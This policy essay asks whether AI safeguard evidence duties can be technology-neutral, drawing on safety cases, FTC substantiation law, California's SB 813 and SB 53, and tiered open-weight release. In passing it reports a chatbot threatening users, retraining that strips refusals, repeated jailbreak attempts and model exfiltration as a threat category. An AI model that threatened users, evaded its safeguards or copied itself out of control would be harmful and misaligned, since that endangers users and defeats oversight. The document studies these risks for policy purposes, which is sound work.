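# Can Evidence Requirements for AI Safeguards Be Technology-Neutral? Frontier, Open-Weight and Other Advanced Systems

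## What an assurance requirement asks for and what neutrality means

An assurance requirement is a legal duty to give another party justified confidence in a claim about a system, through evidence that party can examine. In AI law, these claims mostly concern safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for misuse, or removing hazardous material from its training data. Advanced AI systems differ in what they can do and how they reach users, so lawmakers must decide whether one duty can cover them all. A rule is technology-neutral if it states its aim without naming or favouring a particular technology, design or test.

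Suppose three developers each want to claim that "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon". The first runs a hosted frontier model, a general-purpose system near the top of current capability that people can use only through the company's servers. The second publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The third has a biological design model, a narrow system that is trained on biological data and proposes, say, new protein sequences.

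The claim is too loose to check. A proper safeguard claim specifies who the safeguard stops from doing what, under what conditions and how reliably, but this one gives no conditions or failure rate and doesn't define "help". It also doesn't distinguish between a model that is unable to help and one that could help but is stopped by a safeguard. To show inability, a developer needs tests with serious elicitation, meaning a real effort to bring out the most the model can do, because a model can also score low when testers don't try hard. To show that a safeguard holds, the developer needs tests by people who tried hard to get around it.

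The hosted model at least has a template. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that developers write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Its four parts are the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Their example is an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model falls short of a set of capability red lines, and the evidence includes evaluation reports, expert consultations and outside testers' findings. The scope allows for some further training and a year of expected improvement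 from better prompting and surrounding software. When the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

The open-weight developer can use the same form of safety case, but several items in its scope have no equivalent for an open-weight model. Nobody monitors the model's use. If later improvements exceed the safety case's allowance for them, the developer can write a new safety case but cannot recall the copies already released. The developer's evidence would have to cover what other people might do to the model after release, including deliberately removing its refusals.

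For the maker of the biological design model, the claim may be true but nearly useless. A novice who cannot work in a laboratory gets little from a protein sequence. The concern is trained users, and the claim does not cover them. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could also be useful for biological design tools, though their own proposal is about frontier systems.

So all three could answer the same question in the same format, but a reviewer would see quite different evidence from each. Whether that amounts to one requirement or three depends on what "neutral" means.

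### Senses of neutrality

Lawyers were arguing about technology neutrality long before there were AI statutes. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) observed that advocates of the principle use the term in different senses, and asked whether it is as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". Three senses matter for safeguards. A law may set the same aim for every technology, avoid giving any one design an advantage, or use wording that will still fit technologies not yet invented. A law can be neutral in one of these senses without being neutral in the others.

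European telecommunications law pursued technology neutrality, with unequal results for different networks. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) describes how telephone, cable and mobile networks each had separate rules until a 2002 directive put them all under one competition test. Regulators who applied that test generally left mobile operators alone at the retail level and placed heavy duties on the dominant fixed-line companies. They could make the owner of a copper network open its lines to rivals without asking anything similar of other networks. The approach was still neutral, because regulators reached these different results by applying the same test to each market.

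Radio licences are a subtler case. Since 2009, European law has generally barred regulators from tying a licence to a particular technology. But Maxwell and Bourreau point out that the engineers who divide up the spectrum set channel sizes and interference limits with one or more technologies in mind. An AI rule could also favour a design unintentionally. For example, "Every developer shall monitor accounts for attempts to make biological weapons" names no type of model and would probably remain relevant as the technology changes, but only a developer that hosts its model can obey it.

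Wording meant to last can also fail to be durable or neutral. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed". *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) used the Act as its test case and found many revisions and inconsistent treatment of technologies that were equivalent in substance. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) summarises Greenberg's four reasons. First, legislators cannot predict the burdens of applying an old rule to a new technology. Second, broad wording has unclear boundaries, which people litigate for years because everyone assumes that the statute needs no update. Third, judges differ in how they compare new technologies with old ones. Fourth, a supposedly neutral rule tends to protect the incumbents whose business it was written around. Greenberg proposes drafting for known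 technologies and letting courts and agencies decide about new ones. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's explanation but doubts this proposal, since every narrow category would have unclear boundaries of its own.

The EU's AI Act may be the most useful example, because the different senses of neutrality conflicted there. The 2021 draft regulated uses of AI, whatever the underlying technique. Then ChatGPT and similar systems arrived, with no single use to regulate, and legislators added duties specifically for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that a two-tier version of these duties breached neutrality, because the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, grants that the critics were partly right about the breach but argues that the Act would have been badly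 out of date without those provisions. The Act had been in force for only about a year when he published, so this is early evidence, but the logic seems sound. The law stayed current because it covered the new systems, and in this case naming a technology extended its coverage.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats technology neutrality as a trade-off. Legislation should be abstract enough to outlast particular technologies but concrete enough that people can tell what it requires of them. He suggests several levels of legislation and a mixture of abstract and concrete rules, reviewed periodically. Hildebrandt (2013), writing with a co-author on data protection, argued similarly that neutral law needs technology-specific law to compensate for its effects. If they are right, the choice between neutral and specific rules is better made separately for each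 layer of a legal regime (the duty in the statute, the guidance under it, and the test a reviewer accepts at a given time) than for the regime as a whole.

### Four ways to write the rule

Whether a rule is technology-neutral also depends on what kind of rule it is. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. A technology-based rule prescribes the method a firm must use when it acts. A performance-based rule specifies the result and leaves the means to the firm. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write procedures to deal with them. Under American food-safety law, for example, a meat processor must find each point in production where it can control contamination, set its own limit for that point and keep records.

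Their list does not include a duty to prove one's claims. They treat compulsory disclosure either as a goal of regulation or as an elementary form of management rule. It still makes sense to count proof separately, because the burden is different. In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise, and reporting the use of state-of-the-art tests is not enough. Buhl and colleagues contrast this with a safety framework, a company's general plan for handling the risks of all its frontier systems. A management rule would require the company to have such a plan and keep to it. A proof rule would also require the company to show why keeping to the plan makes this particular system safe enough.

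| Type of rule | Applied to the biological-weapon claim | What the authority must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a method | Every model must have an output filter for biological-weapon content | Know which methods work, and keep up as they change |
| Set an outcome | No novice may get material help from the model | Measure how much help novices get |
| Require a management process | The developer must study biological risks, write a plan and follow it | Tell a serious plan from a paper one |
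| Require proof of claims | The developer must state what its safeguards stop, and how reliably, and hand over the evidence | Judge whether the evidence supports the claim |

Coglianese and Lazer say the choice among their three types of rule depends on two conditions. An outcome rule works well if the authority can measure the harmful output cheaply, and a prescribed method will do if firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. They see the strongest case for management rules where neither condition holds. AI safeguards fit that description rather well. No inspector could observe a rate of one catastrophe in ten million years, and an output filter that is sensible on a company's servers is optional for someone who runs the weights at home.

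Much the same conditions favour proof of claims. Buhl and colleagues list several that they think are likely to hold for frontier AI: experts have trouble specifying good rules, developers know more than regulators, and the developers are few and rich enough to bear the cost. The condition about money applies less well outside frontier AI. A university group that releases a protein model may know more than any regulator about what it has built but have nobody to write a safety case.

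Coglianese and Lazer also offer a small model of whether firms will look for bad news at all. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's payoff from carrying out its plan. The firm learns *M* only after planning and has only an expectation, *E(M)*, before then.

- If *E(M)* exceeds *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm regulates itself.
- If *E(M)* is below *C* but *M* would be positive, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals write reduction plans without obliging them to carry the plans out, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported that they had carried out at least some of the projects.
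- If *E(M)* exceeds *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm plans willingly and then has to be pushed to act.
- If *E(M)* is below *C* and *M* is negative, the law has to compel both steps. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that this is the most common situation.

The problem arises in the third case. A law that only forces firms to act on what they find will lower *E(M)*, and a firm may respond by not looking or by hiding what it found. An AI developer deciding whether to test how much its model helps a novice is in this position. If a bad result creates obligations and ignorance creates none, the developer's least burdensome option is not to run the test. This seems a good reason to make the evidence itself compulsory, whatever else the law requires.

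### Two meanings of "evidence-based"

An assurance requirement makes developers provide evidence about their systems under an existing law. In arguments over whether to legislate at all, by contrast, "evidence-based AI policy" usually means that lawmakers should have strong evidence of harm before they act. In 2024, while California's legislature was considering the AI safety bill SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harms from advanced models. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that posed by existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy.

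Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to argue against them. They mainly object that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies disclose selectively; Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure. A clean record also proves little when failures are rare and large, and they note that nine successful launches preceded the Challenger disaster. A legislature that waits for better evidence may wait indefinitely, because the people who could supply it have no reason to.

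Their answer relies on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. They concede that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation generates evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including model registration, internal and third-party risk assessments, and incident reports. By their count, none of seven jurisdictions fully required a third-party assessment, the measure closest to assurance in the strict sense, as of February 2025. They respond to the objection that these measures are burdensome by arguing that process rules are far less burdensome than substantive ones. The downside of a registration duty, they say, is some unnecessary paperwork.

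That reply works for a duty to file evidence. It works less well if the law also forbids releasing a model until the evidence is good enough, similar to how regulators license nuclear plants. For a developer that cannot produce the evidence, such a duty is a ban, and the concession about substantive regulation then applies to it. The open-weight developer with the biological-weapon claim is the most likely to be in that position. Much of the disagreement about assurance requirements may arise because one side pictures a filing duty and the other pictures a condition of release.

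### Grounds for different proof, and four positions

Four features of a system might justify asking for different evidence. The first is capability, because a developer can argue that a model is unable to cause harm only while that remains true. The second is distribution, which determines which safeguards are still in place when someone misuses the model. Account monitoring, for example, requires a provider that hosts the model. The third is downstream use, which covers what other people build with the model, such as an agent that orders supplies or runs software by itself. The original developer may never have tested these products or known about them. The fourth is risk profile, which covers the harm in question, how bad it could be and who could cause it. Differences in risk profile explain why a claim about novices suits a chatbot better than a protein model.

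People who accept all four still disagree about what the law should do. Some want a single duty on every developer to prove its safeguard claims, with the method left open and a safety case as one way to comply. Others think open-weight models need their own rules because publishing the weights greatly changes what anyone can prove. A third group would write particular tests into the law, because developers who choose their own evidence can choose only what favors them. A fourth group objects to regulating models and to using training-compute thresholds to decide which ones are covered. They would put the duties on companies or particular uses instead.

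## The case for one duty to prove safeguard claims, with methods left open

People who favour a single duty accept that a hosted chatbot and a protein model need different tests, but they don't think the law has to choose the tests. The law can require every developer to state what a safeguard prevents, who might try to defeat it and where the system will run, and then to supply evidence that fits the statement. The evidence therefore changes with the system, as it does for the four imaginary developers below.

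| System | Claim | Threat and setting | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Novices get no material help with a biological weapon | People with free accounts, on servers where staff can watch use and close accounts | Skilled testers' attempts to get past the filters, and records of how quickly staff caught them |
| Open-weight model | The model cannot give that help, even after changes | Anyone who downloads the weights and can afford some retraining | Tests on copies that the testers have retrained to comply |
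| Protein-design model | The model adds little to existing tools for designing toxins | Trained biologists, working on their own machines | A comparison with those tools, run by specialists |
| Purchasing agent | The agent never orders controlled materials without a person's approval | Users who disguise an order, with live suppliers connected | Trials in a replica of the purchasing system, with testers trying to trick the agent |

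The open-weight developer has probably made the hardest claim to prove, and it may conclude that it can't prove it. It would then have to make and prove a weaker claim, for instance that the model adds little to what people can already do with other published models. One advantage of a single duty is that readers could see the developer had weakened its claim, which an exemption for open-weight models would hide.

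A single duty also avoids arguments about which category a system belongs to. Linford criticized narrow copyright rules because every category has unclear edges, and AI products often move between categories. A company may host a model for a year and then publish its weights, or another firm may build an agent on top of a published model. If the law has a chapter for each kind of system, someone has to decide which chapter applies after each change. Under a single duty, the developer has to revise its claim to fit the new setting.

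There is also a scientific reason not to write tests into the duty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that widening the scope from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variance each time. If they are right, a test fixed in a statute would give confidence about the setting its drafters had in mind but little about others.

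This also weakens the case for the single duty. If results from one setting often don't hold in others, an honest developer can prove only narrow claims, but the public mostly cares about broad ones.

### The precedent in advertising law

American advertising law has worked with a duty of this kind for half a century. In 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, decided a case about Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy that Pfizer had advertised as numbing the nerves in burnt skin. The Commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but it established that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before making the claim. Lawyers call this the duty of substantiation. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on what are now known as the Pfizer factors:

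- the type of claim;
- the type of product;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of developing the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

None of these factors is specific to a technology or a test, so the FTC can apply them to a skin cream or a piece of software. They would transfer to AI fairly easily. A claim about mass-casualty weapons would need strong evidence because the consequences of error are so bad. The cost factor would somewhat reduce the burden on the university group with a protein model.

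But for that group, one factor raises the amount of evidence needed and the other lowers it, and there is no formula for combining them. A developer might not learn how much evidence was enough until the FTC objected. Koops worried about this kind of vagueness in abstract laws.

The FTC reduces the uncertainty by applying a firmer standard to health and safety claims. These need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which roughly means tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Because the standard relies on the profession's methods, the evidence it requires changes as those methods improve.

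In two 2015 cases, the FTC applied the standard to a kind of product that nobody had in mind when the agency developed the standard. MelApp and Mole Detective were phone apps that rated the risk of melanoma as low, medium or high from a user's photograph of a mole. The FTC alleged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence that the ratings were accurate. The settlements barred the sellers from claiming that a device detects melanoma unless human clinical testing supported the claim. The FTC needed no law about apps or image analysis, because the sellers had made a specific claim and dermatology already had accepted ways to test whether a diagnostic method works.

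AI evaluation has fewer accepted methods to draw on. If Reuel is right that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even simple systems well, "methods the profession accepts" means much less for a safeguard than for a cancer test. A court could have to choose between rival evaluators with no settled practice to guide it.

Two further differences matter more for the design of a law. First, substantiation applies only to companies that make claims. The sellers of Mole Detective could have avoided the duty by not advertising the app's accuracy, and an AI developer could publish a model and say nothing about its safeguards. Careful wording is a less reliable way to avoid the duty, because advertisers must also substantiate what an advertisement implies. Second, the FTC usually acts after the advertisements have run. The company keeps its evidence on file, and in most cases no outsider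 examines it in advance. That may be tolerable for sunburn cream, but it is much less so for a safeguard against a catastrophe. An AI version of the duty would need to require developers to make claims about serious threats and to let someone else examine the evidence before anything goes wrong.

### California's SB 813

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a California law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, accurately described it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

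The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) begins with a very broad definition of AI, which covers any "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. The definition has no compute threshold and doesn't distinguish between hosted and open-weight models or between general and narrow ones. It covers all four systems in the table above.

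It leaves methods just as open. An auditor that wants to become an IVO must tell the state's Government Operations Agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, and the agency doesn't supply a list. The agency develops criteria for judging applicants, which must at least consider whether an applicant can assess a system's risks and identify suitable metrics, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The agency can also create procedures to suspend or remove an IVO for reasons including misrepresentation, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

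Several clauses are meant to keep the scheme current. The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them to reflect changes in law, technology, industry standards and best practice. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its standards and methods, with redactions where needed to protect trade secrets or security. As far as practicable, the agency must also accept audits written for similar requirements. SB 813 relies on periodic review to keep the duty current, though lawmakers have other options, such as a state-of-the-art clause.

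The last section of the act makes it much weaker. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of building, releasing or running a system in California. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

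So SB 813 leaves methods open and regulates the people who would examine evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to give them any. A developer that would rather not know how its safeguards perform can choose not to have them examined.

The clause about lawsuits gives developers a small reason to ask for an audit. The reason is odd, though, because the clause refers only to the fact that an audit "has been performed" and doesn't mention the result. A developer might hope that commissioning an audit would show a jury it took care, but the audit would also create a document that the other side's lawyers could request. Coglianese and Lazer's worry about firms that prefer not to look for problems applies here too.

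#### What earlier drafts would have done

Earlier versions gave developers a much larger reward. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the successive drafts, which start, strangely, with a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. (Legislators sometimes replace the whole text of a bill that is already moving.) In the first AI version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have certified models and applications under its own plan for keeping risk acceptable, and the plan had to deal with specific threats:

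- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- malign persuasion;
- model autonomy and exfiltration, meaning a model that acts or copies itself outside its developer's control.

If a certified system then injured someone, the developer would have had an affirmative defence and could have defeated the claim by proving that the system was certified at the time. The next draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later draft removed the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final act includes neither the presumption nor the commission.

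Under the first draft, developers would have wanted certification because it offered protection from lawsuits. But private certifiers, each with its own methods, would have competed for their business, which could have encouraged leniency. The more legal protection a certificate gives, the more important it is that someone other than the buyer decides what it requires. The legislature made lenient certification less harmful by reducing that protection, but it did not replace the lost incentive with an obligation.

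The commission draft is the most interesting on neutrality. Seven commissioners, including people from business, academia, civil society, labour and accountancy, would have developed two tiers of standards: minimum compliance standards to show whether a system met existing state law, and advanced safety standards to show whether the system substantially exceeded it. For each standard, the commission was to identify, where applicable, "the category, use case, or type of AI system or model" it was meant for. An auditor of a protein model could therefore have used a different standard from an auditor of a chatbot under the same legal scheme. This is close to the mix of abstract and concrete rules that Koops recommended.

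The legislature also changed what an audit assesses. In the version before the final one, an auditor would have assessed whether a system met minimum requirements of "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security". In the act, an auditor assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. In the previous section's terms, the definition moved from an outcome towards a management process. An auditor could find that a company reviews its filters every month, as its procedures require, without learning whether the filters stop anybody. IVOs must still show that they can assess a system's risks, so nothing prevents them from going further, but the act's definition of a covered audit no longer requires it.

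### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

An earlier California law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025), does require the largest developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a California Legislature text of the bill provides for a civil penalty enforced by the Attorney General.

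That closes the first gap in the advertising analogy, since these companies can no longer stay silent. It also leaves the methods to them. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a lighter successor to SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, with requirements whose details companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

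SB 53 treats the companies it covers the same whether they host their models or publish the weights. But it applies only to general-purpose models above a training-compute threshold, and its framework duty applies only to developers with large revenues. It does not cover the university group or its protein model. SB 53 is therefore neutral about distribution and method, but it does not create a single duty for all advanced systems.

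The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written after the veto by experts Newsom convened, who based their principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explain the idea through what they call an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to escape this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, much as Casper and colleagues wanted process regulation to do. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims.

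This is a good argument for leaving methods open, but it is weaker as a description of what SB 53 achieves, because the law relies far more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. A framework is only a general plan, and SB 53 doesn't require a safety case to support it. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but a California Assembly committee analysis says the requirement was removed to address opponents' concerns. Illinois, which has a similar law, now mandates audits. Singer, Bateman and colleagues themselves think that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and that SB 53 should not be the last word.

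They also list the frameworks' level of detail among the choices that California has to make early. If a company names its tests, the pass marks and the people who run them, the Attorney General can compare those commitments with its conduct. A promise to "conduct appropriate evaluations" gives an outsider almost nothing to check. But being specific also increases a company's legal risk, because the law penalises departures from a framework. Since the law does not require ambitious promises, the company may respond by promising only what it is certain to do.

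SB 53 partly allows for this by letting companies revise their frameworks if they publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. A company can then replace an ageing test without asking permission, but it can also replace a demanding test with an easy one.

### Weak claims and easy tests

The main objection to this approach is that developers who write their own claims and choose their own evidence can write claims that are easy to prove. "The model refuses direct requests for weapon recipes in English" is checkable and true of many models, but a regulator learns little from it about what happens when a determined person rephrases the request. A developer can also test a demanding claim badly, for example by hiring testers for two days, giving them no tools, and reporting that they found nothing.

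Supporters reply that a safety case makes such shortcuts visible, because the developer has to connect its evidence to its conclusion. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot refused 98% of 500 dangerous prompts and concludes that novices cannot get material help with a weapon. A safety case would also have to show that the prompts resemble what a determined person would try, that the ten answers that got through are harmless, and that someone who keeps trying will keep failing.

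The company's arithmetic goes wrong at that last step. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes an account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, provided the person doesn't open another account. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a trick that works can use it again, so these figures may overstate how well the safeguard works.

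The refusal test is identical in both calculations. The lower figure depends on account monitoring, so the company would need evidence that the monitoring works. An open-weight developer with the same refusal rate could not make this argument. In this example, the single duty works as its supporters hope, because asking both developers the same question shows why similar test results support different claims.

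Safety cases already have legal force in other industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case. The operator cannot run the installation until the regulator accepts it. The operator must show that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and has controlled the risks, but it decides how to show this. The same duty covers fixed platforms and mobile drilling rigs, although their hazards differ.

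The offshore duty goes well beyond anything in SB 53 or SB 813 because it forbids operation without an accepted safety case. It would amount to a ban for an open-weight developer that could not produce an acceptable case.

The reply has limits, however. A missing step is visible only to a reader who looks for it, and organisations have filed safety cases that nobody read critically enough, as Britain's Ministry of Defence did for the Nimrod aircraft. The format also doesn't help when the claim itself is weak. A developer could write a flawless argument that its model refuses direct requests in English, and the conclusion would still be nearly worthless.

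To fix that, the law has to limit the developer's choice. It could name the threats that every developer must address, as the first AI draft of SB 813 did for the certifiers' plans, and require a claim about each one. A developer would then have to write "we have no safeguard against retraining by users" where that was true, which is more informative than an omission. The law could also require developers to report every relevant test they ran, including those that went badly, so that a company could not run six tests and submit only the best result. Neither requirement names a test or favours a design. Both would work for a protein model, although its developer could deal with most of the listed threats in a sentence.

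California may be moving in this direction. Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. He also asked for advice on whether the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file under SB 53 should need independent verification. The resulting recommendations, released in November, would have the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the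 Anadolu news agency.

This division of labour would supply most of what SB 813 lacks. The state would decide what developers must show, auditors would work out how to test it, and developers could no longer opt out. Developers would also have less freedom to choose their own evidence, though supporters of open methods may regret that less after considering the two-day test with no tools.

The recommendations have no force unless the legislature adopts them. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January. It is also unclear which companies the duty would cover. The Governor's office describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", while in the Anadolu account they apply to major developers of advanced models. The broader reading would require even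 a small company with a protein model to prove its claims, while the narrower one would give California a common duty only for the developers whose systems are already most alike.

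## The case for separate rules for open-weight models

Some critics of laws that treat hosted and open-weight models alike, such as California's SB 53, want open-weight developers to prove more, and to do so before release, because nobody can recall a published model. Others want these developers to prove less, or to prove different things, because they can't monitor copies that other people hold.

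### More proof before release

If users find a way around a hosted model's refusals, the company can add a filter the next day and close the accounts involved. A company that has published its model's weights can only offer a safer version and hope that people switch to it, and the people it most needs to stop are the least likely to switch. So the evidence for an open-weight model's safeguards has to be good enough on the day of release and allow for retraining methods that nobody has invented yet.

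Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, base the release scheme in *Beyond the Binary* on this point. They doubt that a developer can do much after publishing a model to make up for weak evidence beforehand. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, and standard tests often miss the change.

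They also complain that each company sets its own standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an updated R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's measures of risk. The example shows that companies apply inconsistent standards, but not that R1 was dangerous.

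They would make access depend on how much safety the developer has demonstrated. They don't number the tiers or set thresholds, but they describe four levels of access:

1. Open access, where anyone can download the weights. They expect this to remain appropriate for most systems and don't ask developers to withdraw existing models. Before release, the developer has to assess the model against the best current risk standards and show that release is safe enough.
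2. Verified download, for a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific benefits. The developer gives the weights only to researchers whose credentials it has checked, and those researchers have to meet security standards against leaks and misuse. The precedents are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which both restrict sensitive records to approved users.
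3. Sandbox access, where researchers experiment with the model in a controlled environment but never receive the weights. Somebody has to build, fund and monitor that environment, and Özcan and colleagues think developers who believe in openness should be ready to pay.
4. No release, for a model that the developer cannot release safely. They accept that most of the world might then go without some models.

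Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues suggest organising the evidence in safety cases, so a legislature could combine their scheme with a single duty to prove safeguard claims. The scheme would add a rule that weak evidence leads to narrower access. A model could move to a more open level later if, for instance, better ways of tracing copies made release safer.

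Verified download looks like the least stable of these levels, because one leak turns it into open access. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later. If 200 research groups hold a model's weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A cautious regulator would therefore want nearly the same proof for verified download as for open release. With sandbox access, the weights stay with the host, so a developer could support its claims with much the same evidence as for any hosted model with few users.

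The scheme would also achieve less if only one country adopted it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, he put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If an American regulator had confined Ergo to a sandbox, anyone who wanted a more capable model could have downloaded Kimi. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so Ergo might still have added some risk, but probably less than a test of Ergo alone would suggest. Özcan and colleagues recognise the problem and want national safety institutes to agree on common standards.

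Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, also supports open weights. Its paper *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes steering the EU's public procurement, worth about €2 trillion a year, towards European open-weight developers. The think tank pairs this with tiered release partly because it fears that a single case of misuse could discredit openness altogether.

### Fewer duties, or different ones

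The opposing camp includes far more companies. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other firms published an open letter, available in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, and more than 270 by 3 August.

The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a small business adapt an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They say open weights also create competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks",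 since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

The argument about inspection matters most for an assurance requirement. An open-weight developer's evidence is easier to check in one respect, because outsiders can test its claims without asking permission, whereas for a hosted model they depend on the access the company grants. But most of this checking happens after release. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, users install the patch because they want to be safe, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has no reason to install a safer version.

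Casper and colleagues' objection applies to the demand for demonstrated harms, since few harms will be found if nobody is required to look for them. Still, the letter is mainly an argument against bans and premature restrictions, so a company could sign it and also support a duty to test models and publish the results.

Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips that run downloaded models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that would benefit from those lower prices. Meta and Mistral publish weights themselves. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both sell access to closed models. Anthropic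 is not on the list.

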